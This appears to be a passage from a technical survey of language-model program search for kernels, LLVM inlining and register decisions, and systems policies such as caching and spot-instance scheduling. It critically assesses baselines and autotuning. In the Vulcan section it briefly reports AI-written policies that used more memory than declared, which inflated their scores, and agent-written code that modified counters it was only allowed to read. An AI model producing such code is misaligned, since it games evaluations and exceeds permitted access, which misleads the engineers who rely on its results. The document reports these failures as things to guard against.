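KernelEvolve keeps candidate kernels in a tree, where each kernel is a child of the one it came from. A candidate's score is its speedup over PyTorch's compiled code, or zero if the kernel is incorrect. The system can choose the next parent greedily, with an evolutionary algorithm, or with a tree search that balances good candidates against little-explored ones. A language-model agent then edits the parent's code using error messages, profiling data, and a library of hardware documents. The documents matter most for MTIA, because public training data contains nothing about how to program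 it.

One task was a one-dimensional convolution, which slides a small window of weights along a sequence, here a user's past activity. PyTorch has a function for this, but engineers know it is faster to reshape the sequence into a flat image and use the more heavily optimized routine for images. The table shows the generated kernel's speedup over both methods at the size Meta uses.

| Chip | Speedup over the direct function | Speedup over the workaround |
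|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77× | 1.35× |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75× | 1.25× |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54× | 1.06× |
| MTIA v3 | 6.54× | 4.71× |

On the MI350, an engineer who already knew the workaround would gain almost nothing. The gain on MTIA is large partly because a new chip has little optimized software.

In Meta's profile, the generated kernel's main convolution step takes about twice as long as the one in NVIDIA's library. But the workaround spends even more time rearranging the data before and after the convolution, which the generated kernel avoids by working on the original layout. The generated kernel is also specialized, and on one much wider input that Meta hadn't optimized for, it ran at half the speed of the workaround. Meta switches back to the library wherever the generated kernel is slower.

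KernelEvolve still depends on autotuning. For the convolution, the language model wrote the kernel's structure and listed more than 20 combinations of block sizes and other settings, and an ordinary autotuner chose among them for each input. Meta says several other kernels got substantial speedups mainly from longer lists of settings, compiler options and small changes to memory access. Some of the gains credited to program search in this field therefore come from more thorough autotuning of templates written by a language model.

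In other cases KernelEvolve went beyond tuning and changed the algorithm. One kernel sorts numbers into bins with given borders. The usual method is binary search, which repeatedly halves the list of borders. KernelEvolve's version compares each number with every border and counts how many it exceeds. With borders at 0.3 and 0.6, the number 0.4 exceeds one border and goes into bin 1. This takes more comparisons, but it is faster for three to ten borders because the chip can process many numbers at once without branching. The kernel ran 2.9 to 9.3 times as fast as compiled PyTorch on the older MTIA v2i and 2.3 to 3.1 times as fast on MTIA v3.

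Another preprocessing kernel replaces known ID numbers with their positions in a list. On MTIA v2i, PyTorch lacked some of the operations this needs and ran them on the CPU instead, so the speedup of up to 4.1 times partly reflects the time PyTorch lost by moving that work. On MTIA v3, which supports more of the operations, the best speedup was 1.36 times. Simple operations left even less room for improvement, and after 50 search steps the generated kernel for adding two arrays ran at only 70% of the speed of compiled PyTorch.

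KernelEvolve also produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks, a *fast*₀ score of 100%, which can include kernels slower than PyTorch. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes another system that solved all 250. A newer version gives hardware measurements to a group of cooperating agents, and its Level 1 kernels were on average 1.56 times as fast as those from the default `torch.compile`. The gain over eager PyTorch could be smaller, since the compiler's overhead can be large on single operations.

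### Encrypted computation on TPUs

Gorantala and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve against a stronger kind of baseline, libraries that experts had written for a particular chip. *Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a cloud provider could process medical records that it can't read. These calculations are between a hundred and a hundred thousand times slower than the same calculations on unencrypted data. Jaxite and CROSS are libraries that run two such encryption schemes on TPUs.

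The search ran on 100 TPU v5e chips for up to 24 hours. It made *bootstrapping* in Jaxite 2.5 times as fast. Bootstrapping is a compute-intensive operation that keeps encrypted data usable as calculations continue. In CROSS, the search made rotation 1.31 times as fast and multiplication 1.18 times as fast.

The researchers first had AlphaEvolve speed up one polynomial multiplication by itself, but this didn't make the whole operation faster. They got better results by scoring candidates on the time for complete bootstrapping. They also found that the tests for one logic gate covered only some of the values in its lookup table, and extended them to cover the rest. For bootstrapping, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the results and compared them with the expected answers. A programmer still reviews the winning code before it enters the library, because nobody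 has an automatic way to prove that the old and new programs are equivalent.

Three edits account for most of the bootstrapping gain. The first unrolled a loop by a factor of eight so that several steps could share the same data, which cut the time from 10 to 7.8 milliseconds. The second split a large block of data in two so that the chip could load one part while working on the other, which cut the time to 6.3 milliseconds. An autotuner could have found both of these edits if its template had included settings for them.

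The third edit, which gave the largest single gain, removed a step in the experts' code that converted certain numbers to 8-bit integers before multiplying them. The step was unnecessary because these numbers always lie between 0 and 255, and the 16-bit format they were already in represents every whole number in that range exactly. Without the conversion, bootstrapping took 4 milliseconds. An autotuner could have found this edit only if an engineer had first suspected that the conversion was unnecessary and added a setting to switch it off. Gorantala and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve's code with the experts' libraries, not with autotuned versions of them, so they don't show how much of the 2.5-fold speedup required a language model.

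## Compiler decisions: neural policies and evolved code in LLVM

A compiler makes thousands of small decisions as it turns source code into machine instructions. LLVM, the open-source compiler framework that Google uses for C++, has been able to use a neural network for one of these decisions since 2020. In 2025 Google used AlphaEvolve to write ordinary C++ for the same decision. The engineer Mircea Trofin worked on both projects. Google has published scores for a learned policy and an evolved program on the same software in LLVM, whereas it gave no scores for the reinforcement learning approach it rejected forBorg.

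### Why inlining can shrink a program

*Inlining* replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Suppose a function has 20 instructions and each call to it takes four. If only one place in the program calls it, the function and the call total 24 instructions. After inlining, the compiler can delete the original, which leaves 20. If ten places call it, the total is 60 instructions before inlining and 200 after.

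But a copy can be much shorter than the original, because the compiler can simplify it to suit its new surroundings. Take this function:

```
int price(int amount, bool member) {
    if (member) return amount - 5;
    // a long calculation for everyone else
}
```

Where the program calls `price(a, true)`, the compiler can evaluate the test in advance, so the copy shrinks to the single subtraction `a - 5`. If all ten calls are like this, inlining cuts the 60 instructions to ten.

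Inlining decisions also affect each other. Copying one function into a second makes the second longer and therefore less attractive to copy into a third. Finding the best combination of decisions is NP-hard, so compilers rely on heuristics. LLVM's handwritten rule estimates how long a copy would be after simplification and inlines the function if the estimate is below a threshold. Engineers have tuned this threshold and its many adjustments for years.

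### MLGO's learned policy

*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced the handwritten inlining rule with a neural network in the compiler mode that minimizes program size. In the terms of the three-job example, the state is the program's call graph and the call being considered, the action is to inline that call or not, and the reward is the number of bytes saved.

Processing the whole graph at every call would slow the compiler down too much, so the state given to the network is only 11 numbers, including the number of constant arguments, the number of places that call the function, and LLVM's own cost estimate. The bytes saved by a single decision are also unknown at this stage, because the compiler hasn't produced machine code yet. The researchers therefore compiled a whole module, the unit of code a compiler processes at one time, and gave every decision in it the same reward,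 the total reduction in the module's size.

They trained networks in two ways. One was a policy gradient method called PPO, a refinement of REINFORCE. Its network first learned to imitate LLVM's handwritten rule and then improved by trial and error. The other was *evolution strategies*, which ignores individual decisions. It makes *n* copies of the network, adds random noise *εᵢ* to the weights *θ* of each, compiles with all of them, and updates the weights by

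*θ* ← *θ* + (*α*/*nσ*) Σᵢ *F*(*θ* + *σεᵢ*) *εᵢ*.

*F* is the size reduction a copy achieves, *σ* is the strength of the noise and *α* is the learning rate. The weights move furthest in the directions that made programs smaller. Like plain program search, this method needs just one score per candidate, but it can change only the weights of a fixed network.

The table gives the reductions in machine code size compared with LLVM's handwritten rule, measured on the internal search application that Trofin and colleagues used for training.

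| | Policy gradient | Evolution strategies | Evolution strategies, deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size reduction | 4.95% | 3.74% | 5.94% |
| Parallel processes | 100 | 488 | 488 |
| Training time | about 12 hours | about 60 hours | about 150 hours |

With the same network, the policy gradient method got a better result with about 4% of the computation. The deeper network did best, but training it took about 60 times as much computation as the policy gradient run, and the researchers don't report a policy gradient run with a network that deep. The policies also shrank programs they had not been trained on, by up to 7% in the reported results. Four months later, after both the programs and the compiler had changed, the policies still beat the handwritten rule, though by somewhat less.

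LLVM includes the trained network as compiled code with fixed weights, so the same source always produces the same program. The network adds 115 kilobytes to the compiler and about 1% to compile time. Separate code checks whether inlining a call is allowed, so a bad decision by the network can make a program larger but not incorrect. Trofin says in *ML Guided Optimizations (‘MLGO’)* that Google began using the network around 2020 for Fuchsia, an operating system for its Assistant devices, and in mid-2022 for Chrome on Android.

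### Magellan's evolved C++

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) evolved a C++ function for the place in LLVM where the network makes its decision. The function receives a call and returns yes or no, and the first version always returned no. For each candidate, the evaluator rebuilt the compiler, used it to build an internal search application, and measured the finished program's size. The same checks as before kept candidates from producing incorrect programs.

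Chen and colleagues tried two versions of the task. In one, the evolved code could use only the 38 inputs that LLVM by then prepared for the network. After a day and a half, the best heuristic made the application 4.27% smaller than LLVM's handwritten rule did. In the other version, the code could call any of LLVM's interfaces and inspect the program directly. That search started more slowly, with more failed attempts, but reached a 5.23% reduction in the same time.

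In a further change, the language model wrote the logic and exposed its numerical constants as compiler settings, and an autotuner tried ten combinations of values for each version of the logic. The search then passed 5% in about five hours and 100 samples, and the share of invalid candidates fell from over 65% to 13%.

Most of that fall could come from testing each working heuristic more times, so it doesn't show that the model wrote better code. Suppose 65 of every 100 heuristics still fail, and each failure counts as one sample. The 35 that work are now tested with ten settings each, which makes 350 valid samples, so the 65 failures are only 16% of the total. Reusing each heuristic this way still saves time, because changing a setting doesn't require rebuilding the compiler.

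The published heuristic for reducing binary size has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's handwritten rule, which also has to serve other goals. It inlines any function of fewer than ten instructions, and any function of up to 150 instructions that is called from only one place. For most others, it compares a weighted instruction count with a budget, where calls, branches and returns count 3, memory operations count 2, and simple arithmetic counts 1.

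Suppose a function called from several places has 12 arithmetic instructions, five memory operations, two branches and a return. Its weighted count is 12 + 10 + 9 = 31. In code that the compiler should keep small, the budget starts at 5 and each argument of the expected type adds 7. A call with two ordinary arguments therefore has a budget of 19, and the heuristic doesn't inline the function. Each constant argument adds another 10, so if both arguments are constants the budget is 39. The heuristic then inlines the function, on the assumption that the copy will shrink as `price` did.

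### Evolved code against the deployed network

Chen and colleagues compared the evolved heuristic with the network then in use at Google. The heuristic reduced the size of more than ten production programs by 8.79% on average, compared with 8.52% for the network, and did better on most of them. On four monthly snapshots of the search application, it reduced size by 5.75% to 5.95%, slightly more than the network.

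However, the network was about two years old. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) noted in an October 2025 slide presentation, also called *Magellan*, that they had not retrained it, and they described the two averages as "on par".

The network's developers had also trained it on a different measure of success. They used evolution strategies on a large body of Google's code and then *offline imitation learning*, which learns from recorded decisions of existing policies. In both stages, they scored modules separately. *Offline Imitation Learning from Multiple Baselines with Applications to Compiler Optimization* (2024) acknowledges that module sizes don't simply add up to the size of the finished program, because the compiler optimizes further when it links the modules together. The evolved heuristic was scored on the finished program, as in the comparison. A lead of 0.27 percentage points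 could easily come from this difference or from the network's age. Retraining the network on current code with the new measure would have been a much better test of the two methods, but Chen and colleagues don't report doing so.

The results on the search application suggest another explanation. If the heuristic beat the network only slightly there, the network probably saved more than the 4.27% that program search saved with the same inputs. The evolved code's advantage may then come from being able to look up anything in the program being compiled. This is uncertain, because the 4.27% comes from a search without the autotuner and from a different snapshot of the application.

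In their May 2026 post, Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve provided insights for compiler strategies that reduced the storage footprint of software by "nearly 9%". This is probably the 8.79% reduction from Magellan. They don't name Magellan, but they thank Chen, Trofin and Amir Yazdanbakhsh, who all worked on it. If so, the reduction is relative to LLVM's handwritten rule, and software that already used the network would shrink by only about another 0.3% on average.

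Google has not said that evolved code has replaced the network in production. In November 2025, Chen (2025) proposed a patch, *Add EvolutionInlineAdvisor*, that would add an "evolution" mode to LLVM alongside its existing modes for networks. The patch contained the empty starting function, which inlines only when required, but no evolved heuristic.

### Inlining for speed

Measuring a program's speed takes longer than measuring its size, and the result varies from run to run. Trofin and colleagues expected that training a network on real running times would take too many runs, so they planned to reward it with estimates instead. Program search can work with a few hundred candidates, so Chen and colleagues could time a real program, the clang compiler. They compared their heuristics with LLVM's handwritten rule for speed, with LLVM's other major optimizations switched on.

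The search again began with a function that never inlines. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro and 40 combinations of settings per round, it stalled after 60 rounds with a clang 2.4% slower than the baseline. The October slides give a final figure of −0.2% for the same task, and the later paper doesn't explain the difference. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro, also starting from scratch, failed to beat the baseline in 100 rounds, which took about a week. The search beat the baseline only when Gemini 3 Pro continued from the best heuristic Gemini 2.5 Pro had written, producing a clang that was 0.61% faster.

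The starting point evidently mattered as much as the model. AlphaDev's designers had similarly found that random search matched their agent on short sorting routines only when it started from a near-optimal program. MLGO's policy gradient network also had a head start, since it first learned to imitate LLVM's rule. None of the inlining searches Chen and colleagues describe started from that rule, so it's unclear whether program search could have reached the same result sooner by improving the rule.

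In the winning heuristic, the language model had suggested a basic budget of 60 and a multiplier of 3 for calls that run often. The autotuner raised them to 200 and 10. Both are the highest values in the ranges the model had set, so wider ranges might have produced a faster compiler. The heuristic also has a low threshold for the multiplier, applying it to any call that runs more than an eighth as often as the function containing it. Such a call has a budget of at least 2,000 unless another rule reduces it.

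On the comp.compilers newsgroup, Derek (2026) complained that Chen and colleagues give results to two decimal places without error bars. The objection is fair for the 0.61% figure, which comes from a single chain of searches on one program. He also wrote that they merely used a language model to choose tuning parameters for a well-established optimization. This understates the inlining work, in which the model wrote the decision logic and left most of the tuning to a separate program.

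Chen and colleagues write that it is unclear which properties, "if any", make their approach competitive with neural policies at finding good rules, since evaluation takes a lot of compute for both. They do claim practical advantages, because engineers can ship and maintain the result like any other C++ code and don't have to build a neural network into the compiler for each new decision.

### Register allocation and code layout

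A processor can work directly only with values in its *registers*, and it has a few dozen of these at most. When a program needs more values at once, the compiler has to keep some in slower memory. LLVM puts the values in a queue and assigns registers in order of priority, which it calculates with a complicated handwritten rule.

Magellan's search replaced this rule with a constant. Every value gets the same priority, so LLVM handles them in the order they joined the queue. On a large search workload, the constant was only 0.15% slower than the handwritten rule, compared with a gap of 0.55% at the start of Magellan's search. This suggests that the elaborate rule contributes very little on this workload.

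Google has used a learned policy in register allocation since 2022, but Magellan's result isn't a comparison of program search with reinforcement learning. According to LLVM's *Machine Learning* documentation, the learned policy handles *eviction*, the choice of which value to remove from a register to make room for another, while Magellan changed only the order of the queue.

*AI-PROPELLER* (Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used Magellan to decide where blocks of machine code should sit in memory. Programs run faster when blocks that execute one after another are close together. Google's layout tool, Propeller, already rearranged blocks within each function. It could also mix blocks from different functions, but had no rule for doing so in a way that made programs faster.

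The search took 2.7 days, with 12 rounds of AlphaEvolve and 1,200 autotuner trials. The resulting policy made clang 1.6% faster than the best existing layout method did. When the researchers forced each function's blocks back together, the gain fell to about 0.3%, so most of it came from mixing blocks from different functions. To measure such small differences, they fixed the processor's clock speed, switched off features that cause random variation, and ran each candidate ten times. Repeated runs then differed by no more than 0.04%.

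Derek's objection about tuning parameters fits this case better. The published policy differs from the earlier rule in three numbers and in how it sorts the finished groups of blocks. One of the numbers is the longest forward jump the rule considers, which rose from 1,024 bytes to 3,059. The sorting change was necessary for mixing functions, but an autotuner could have found the numbers.

The tuned parameter values also transferred poorly between programs. The policy evolved on clang helped two database programs, but it made no difference to Google Search until the autotuner retuned its parameters, which made Search 0.23% faster. Trofin and colleagues had rejected parameter tuning for MLGO in 2021 because, in their experience, values that suit one program often don't suit another.

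Magellan needed little adaptation for problems outside LLVM. Chen and colleagues applied it to a public contest on dividing a neural network's work among several accelerators. They had Gemini write a first solution from the contest's problem description, then evolved that solution for a week. According to the October slides, the result ranked fourth among 20 teams at that point.

### Choosing the order of compiler passes

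Compilers optimize code in a series of steps called *passes*, and their order matters. Consider this fragment:

```
x = 4;
if (x > 5) print_warning();
```

One pass replaces `x` in the test with 4, which makes the condition false. Another deletes code that can never run. In this order, they remove the test and the warning. In the opposite order, the deletion pass removes nothing because the condition has not yet been made false. LLVM has more than 100 passes, so there are over 10²⁰ possible sequences of just ten.

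Researchers used reinforcement learning for this problem before they used language models. AutoPhase (2019) trained an agent to choose the order of compiler passes in software that turns C programs into circuits. CompilerGym (2022) gave researchers ready-made environments in which an agent could apply passes and receive rewards from a real compiler.

Meta's LLM Compiler instead uses a language model trained to predict sequences of optimization passes that reduce the number of instructions (*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Newer systems let the model test its answers. *AwareCompiler* (2025) prompts a model to look up a recommended sequence, count the instructions left after applying it, and revise it if LLVM's standard sequence for reducing program size does better. *Compiler-R1* (2025) uses a similar procedure and falls back on the standard sequence when a search finds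 nothing better. Both describe a program to the model with counts of things like branches and memory operations, called "autophase" features after the earlier reinforcement learning work.

A program with fewer instructions isn't always faster, so *ECCO* (2026) asks the model for pass sequences that reduce execution time, and *AutoPass* (2026) has four agents revise a sequence using measured running times. AutoPass also selects the important functions first, since a large program won't fit in a prompt. According to the survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), language models have trouble optimizing large programs directly. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) uses an agent that chooses between running existing passes and having a model rewrite the code. Rewriting allows changes that no pass can make, but it lacks the assurance of well-tested passes.

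Some of this work still uses reinforcement learning. Compiler-R1 uses it to train the language model itself, and *WarmTuner* (2026) uses it to give an autotuner a good starting point for each program.

Most of these systems also have to find a new sequence of passes for each program, whereas Magellan spends days finding a rule that then becomes part of the compiler and takes little compute to apply. A language model that takes minutes to choose passes could be worthwhile for a program that runs on thousands of servers, but it would be far too slow for a developer who recompiles every few minutes.

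## Caching, load balancing and scheduling policies in systems research

Operating systems, networks and databases have to make decisions while they run, such as which data to keep in a fast cache or which machine should run the next job. Much of *systems research*, the branch of computer science that builds this software, consists of finding better rules for these decisions. Most of the rules are handwritten heuristics, but from about 2017 researchers also trained neural networks to make the decisions.

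### Learned policies and why few reached production

Pensieve, from 2017, is a purpose-built RL optimizer for video streaming. A video player downloads a film in segments of around four seconds and chooses the quality of each one. If the connection carries 2,000 kilobits per second and the player has six seconds of video in reserve, a segment at 4,300 kilobits per second takes 8.6 seconds to arrive and the picture freezes, while one at 1,850 takes 3.7 seconds and playback continues. The choice is difficult because nobody knows how fast the connection will be a few seconds later. According to *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026), Pensieve's network takes 25 numbers as input, including measurements from the last eight segments, and picks one of six quality levels. The goal is high average quality with few freezes and few abrupt changes in quality.

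Decima (2019) schedules data-processing jobs on a cluster of machines. Each job has several stages, some of which need the results of others. A neural network takes the graph of these dependencies as input and selects which stage to run next and how many machines to give it. In tests by their designers, Pensieve balanced video quality and smooth playback better than the handwritten rules of the time, and Decima finished jobs sooner on average than hand-tuned schedulers.

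In HALP, Google's learned cache for YouTube, a heuristic selects a few candidate videos for removal, and a small neural network chooses among them. This takes little computation. HALP is one of the few learned policies of this kind to reach production.

Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, agree that neural policies can clearly outperform fixed heuristics. They attribute their lack of adoption to opaque behavior, complicated training and deployment, safety concerns, and the time a network takes to produce each decision. If one processor core handles 200,000 cache requests a second, it has five microseconds for each. LRU only has to move an entry to the front of a list, while a network with thousands of weights could use up much of that time. Workloads can also drift, as when the requests reaching a web cache change with the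 time of day, and a policy trained on the old pattern then performs worse without producing an error an engineer could trace.

An evolved program should run faster and be easier to debug, but it doesn't obviously solve the problem of drift, since it too comes from a search on recorded workloads.

### Five searches at Berkeley

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried program search on 11 systems problems at UC Berkeley. They call the approach AI-Driven Research for Systems and mostly used OpenEvolve. The table shows the four problems they describe in detail, one of which has two versions.

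| Problem | Baseline | Reported result | Search time | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap cloud machines, one region | Uniform Progress, a published policy | 7% higher savings on average | 5 hours | under $20 |
| Cheap cloud machines, several regions | the team's own extension of Uniform Progress | 26% lower cost | 1 hour | up to $5 |
| Expert placement | an AI company's unpublished program | same balance, 5 times as fast | about 5 hours | under $10 |
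| Language-model queries over SQL tables | GGR, a published algorithm | similar cache use, 3 times as fast | about 1 hour | under $7 |
| Ordering database transactions | Shortest Makespan First, a published algorithm | 34% shorter schedule | under 2 hours | under $20 |

For the last three, the paper's summary gives different figures: 2 times as fast, 3.9 times as fast, and 20% better. The times and costs leave out the researchers' work on prompts and evaluators, which took a few hours to a few days per problem.

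### Renting machines that may disappear

Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called *spot instances*, at 60% to 90% below the normal price, but can take them back at any time. A job with a deadline can use them when they are available and switch to normal machines when it has to. Each switch requires some setup time.

Uniform Progress compares the work done so far with an even pace toward the deadline. For example, a six-hour job due in ten hours should have three hours of work done after five hours. The policy takes a spot instance whenever one is available. If none is, it uses a normal machine when the job is behind and waits when the job is ahead. This works badly when spot instances don't last. If setup takes 12 minutes and each instance disappears after 15, the user pays for 15 minutes to get three minutes of work done.

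The evolved program tracks recent spot-instance availability and classifies the supply as stable, moderate or unstable. When the supply looks unstable and the job has time to spare, the program skips a spot instance and waits for a better one. When time gets short, it rents a normal machine and keeps it until the job has rebuilt a safety margin. It saved up to 16.7% more than Uniform Progress on individual workloads and met every deadline.

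The search started from a simple greedy rule. Starting from Uniform Progress, a stronger policy, gave worse results, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to restricted exploration. But the inlining searches for faster programs beat the baseline only when they continued from a good heuristic, so there seems to be no general rule about how good the starting program should be.

No published policy existed for scheduling across several regions. The evolved program looks for cheap machines in other regions while a job has time to spare, then prioritizes immediate progress once it doesn't. The 26% gain is over a baseline that tries the other regions in a fixed rotation, which isn't hard to beat.

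### Placing experts on GPUs

A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Some experts receive more text than others, so the GPUs that hold them can become overloaded while other GPUs are idle. The load balancer makes extra copies of the busiest experts and spreads all the copies across the GPUs. It has to do this again whenever the load changes, so it must be fast.

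Suppose six experts have loads of 10, 8, 7, 5, 4 and 2, and there are three GPUs with room for two experts each. The search began with DeepSeek's open-source program, which uses the same greedy method as longest-first scheduling and always assigns the heaviest remaining expert to the least loaded GPU with room. The first three experts go to GPUs 0, 1 and 2. GPU 2 now has the lowest load, 7, so it gets the 5. GPU 1 then gets the 4, and GPU 0 gets the 2. Each GPU ends up with a load of 12.

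The evolved program gets the same placement without comparing any loads. It deals out the sorted experts in a zigzag:

| | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass, left to right | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Second pass, right to left | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

An expert's position in the sorted list alone determines its GPU. For example, the expert with load 4 is at position 4, counting from zero. Dividing 4 by the three GPUs gives 1 with remainder 1, so the expert belongs to the second pass, which runs backwards, and goes to GPU 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The program can calculate this for all the experts at once, while DeepSeek's version has to place them one at a time in a slow Python loop.

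The zigzag can balance loads less evenly than the greedy method because it ignores how large they are. With loads of 9, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 on two GPUs with three places each, the greedy method gives totals of 11 and 9, and the zigzag gives 12 and 8. On the test data, however, both methods reached a balance of 0.66, so the search made balancing faster without improving the result. Balance is the average load divided by the highest, so the busiest GPU still had about one and a half times the average load.

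DeepSeek's load-balancing program took about 540 milliseconds, an unpublished program took 19.6, and the evolved program took 3.7. The unpublished program already used a zigzag, so the search rediscovered a known idea and implemented it more efficiently. Cheng and colleagues point out that the language models are very unlikely to have seen the unpublished program in training. The zigzag brought no improvement when it first appeared in the search, and the large gain came once the search applied it in several stages of the balancing.

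### Queries over tables and the order of transactions

Some databases let a user run a language model on every row of a table, for instance to judge whether each product review is positive. If a prompt begins with the same text as the previous one, the model can reuse its stored calculations for that part. Putting the product's name before the review saves computation when neighboring rows concern the same product. But a table with *n* rows and *m* columns has *n*! × (*m*!)ⁿ possible orders, since each row can have its own order of columns. A table with three rows and two columns has 48 possible orders, and one with ten rows and five columns has more than 10²⁷.

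The published algorithm, GGR, finds a value that would save a lot of text, groups the rows that contain it, and repeats the process inside each group, recounting the values every time. The evolved program counts the values only once. It splits large tables into blocks, then goes down the rows and moves values that match the previous row to the front, longest first. It also replaces slow calls to a data-handling library with plain Python.

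The score was

0.5 × (share of text reused) + 0.5 × 1/(1 + running time).

If the running time is in seconds, cutting it from three seconds to one adds 0.125 to the score, as much as reusing another 25% of the text. With these weights, it's unsurprising that the search improved speed and left reuse about the same.

The last problem comes from databases, where two transactions that change the same record can't run at once. The Shortest Makespan First algorithm builds a schedule by comparing a few waiting transactions, for example eight, and adding the one that lengthens the schedule least. Under the original conditions, where the program must decide quickly and can't revise the order, the search only reproduced this algorithm. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the model had read the paper that introduced it.

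The 34% gain is for a different version of the problem, in which the program knows the whole batch in advance. The evolved program sorts the transactions by how many records they write, tries each one in every possible position, and then swaps random pairs. With 500 transactions, one round of trying every position evaluates 250,000 complete schedules. Shortest Makespan First was not designed to use that much information or time, so the result shows that the search adapts an algorithm quickly to new conditions, but not that the evolved program is better at the original problem.

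### The same problems with repeated runs

The students who worked on these searches in the summer of 2025 used different settings. In December, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated most of the searches under common rules in *Let the Barbarians In*. They used OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, a system that improves candidates by having a model reflect in writing on the test results. They ran each system with GPT-5 and with Gemini 3 Pro, three times per problem for 100 rounds, which gives six averages for each problem, one for each pairing of system and model.

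| Problem | Human baseline | Range of the six averages | Better is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap machines, one region | 101.7 | 95.7 to 112.7 | lower |
| Cheap machines, several regions | 92.3 | 79.5 to 81.5 | lower |
| Expert placement | 0.127 | 0.118 to 0.134 | higher |
| Queries over SQL tables | 0.692 | 0.710 to 0.729 | higher |
| Ordering transactions | 2,725 | 3,616 to 4,239 | higher |
| Copying data between clouds | 626 | 690 to 955 | lower |

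All six averages beat the human baseline on five of the ten problems. All six were worse than the baseline on two, copying data between clouds and improving a team of language-model agents. Results on the other three were mixed.

Some of the headline results look less dependable when runs are averaged. In the one-region spot problem, only GEPA beat Uniform Progress on average. OpenEvolve, which had produced the 7% gain in a run of 400 rounds, did worse on average than the human policy with both models. For expert placement, ShinkaEvolve found a program that took 1.51 milliseconds, 13 times as fast as the unpublished one, but its average score was below the human baseline with both models, so that program came from an unusually good run.

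*Let the Barbarians In* also says that the best transaction program shortened the schedule by 60%. That figure is probably the increase in score. If the score is inversely proportional to the schedule's length, a 60% higher score means a schedule about 38% shorter, which is close to the earlier 34%.

A single search costs at most $30, so a user can run several and keep the best result. Unreliability is therefore more acceptable in a search than in a training run that takes weeks. But none of the ten baselines is a learned policy, so the experiment doesn't compare program search with reinforcement learning.

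### A cache policy for one workload

PolicySmith, a system by Dwivedula and colleagues, searches for the best rule for one workload on one machine rather than a single rule that works everywhere. They later showed why this might be worthwhile for caches. In *Vulcan* (2025), they ran 17 standard policies on 106 recorded workloads, or *traces*, and no policy was best on even half of them.

For caching, PolicySmith evolves one function, `priority`, which scores each object, and the cache discards the object with the lowest score. The search began with LRU and a rule that keeps the most frequently used objects. GPT-4o mini, a small model, wrote 25 candidates in each of 20 rounds, and the best two so far served as examples for the next round. Evaluating the candidates in one search took 5.5 hours of processor time, and the model calls for eight searches cost about $7 in total.

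The published heuristic starts like this, where `past` is a record of an object that the cache discarded earlier:

```
score = 20 * count - age / 300 - size / 500
if object is in past:
    score += 15 * past.count + past.age / 150
else:
    score -= 40
```

Suppose object A has had five requests, the last of them 3,000 time units ago, and takes up 10,000 bytes. The first line gives it a score of 100 − 10 − 20 = 70. Object B has had one request, 300 units ago, and takes up 1,000 bytes, so it scores 20 − 1 − 2 = 17. If neither has been in the cache before, both lose 40 and the cache discards B, whereas LRU would discard A. But if the cache had discarded B earlier, after four requests and at an age of 1,500, B gains 60 + 10 instead of losing 40. B then scores 87 and A scores 30, so the cache keeps B, which it had wrongly discarded before, and discards A.

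Further lines adjust the score for unusually large, old or popular objects. One of them seems to be wrong. It is meant to penalize objects that nobody has requested for a long time, but it compares the timestamp of the last request with an age, which is a duration. Once the cache has been running for a while, the penalty would rarely apply. The heuristic still performed well, and nothing in the search selects against an error that doesn't hurt performance.

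Dwivedula and colleagues ran eight searches, each on a different trace. Every resulting heuristic matched or beat all 14 standard policies on the trace used in its search. Two of those policies, LeCaR and Cacheus, learn while they run by shifting weight between simple rules. Both are much simpler than Pensieve or Decima, but they at least allow a comparison between evolved code and learning policies in the same simulator.

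### Generated code inside a kernel

Dwivedula and colleagues tested PolicySmith on *congestion control* in the kernel, the core of an operating system. Congestion control determines how much data a computer may send before it has to wait for confirmation that earlier data arrived. A kernel bug can crash the whole machine, so this was riskier than testing cache rules in a simulator, where a faulty rule does no harm.

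The generated function runs as an eBPF program instead of being compiled directly into the Linux kernel. Linux accepts these small programs only after checking them with a built-in verifier. A handwritten module does the surrounding work and records recent delays, while the generated function calculates the new limit and writes it to a shared table.

Of 100 candidates, 63 passed the verifier on the first attempt, and another 19 passed after the model saw the error message. The typical mistakes were floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel doesn't allow, and division without a check for zero. In the cache search, 92% of candidates compiled on the first attempt.

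A rule can pass the verifier and still perform poorly. On an emulated connection, the accepted candidates used from 23% to 98% of the available capacity. The researchers meant this as a test of safety and report no comparison with the standard Linux rules.

*Vulcan* shows why checks of this kind matter for caches too. Dwivedula and colleagues first let Claude Opus 4.5 write complete cache policies with few restrictions. The best policy from one evolutionary search had a declared metadata size of 16 bytes per object but used up to 40, so the simulated cache held more objects than it had room for. They also had a coding agent write ten policies independently. Four of these changed internal counters they were only supposed to read. Another freed the same memory twice, which the tests missed because they never triggered the bug.

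Limiting the model to choosing among eight objects selected by LRU avoided such errors, but the best result was almost identical to LRU. *Vulcan* therefore has the model write decision functions in a small language called Anvil, which has no pointers, recursion or unlimited loops. Any valid Anvil program is certain to finish and can't corrupt memory. Tested library code supplies averages and other statistics, so the functions can still use a detailed history. In the best cases, Dwivedula and colleagues report half as many cache misses as the baselines and 14% better application performance on machines with fast and slow memory.

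### Unseen workloads and real machines

The main objection to all these results is that a search may fit its test traces or simulator instead of the problem. The risk grows with the number of candidates, since the best of thousands may score highest partly by luck. *CACHEFORGE* (2026), for example, generated 10,687 policies for processor caches.

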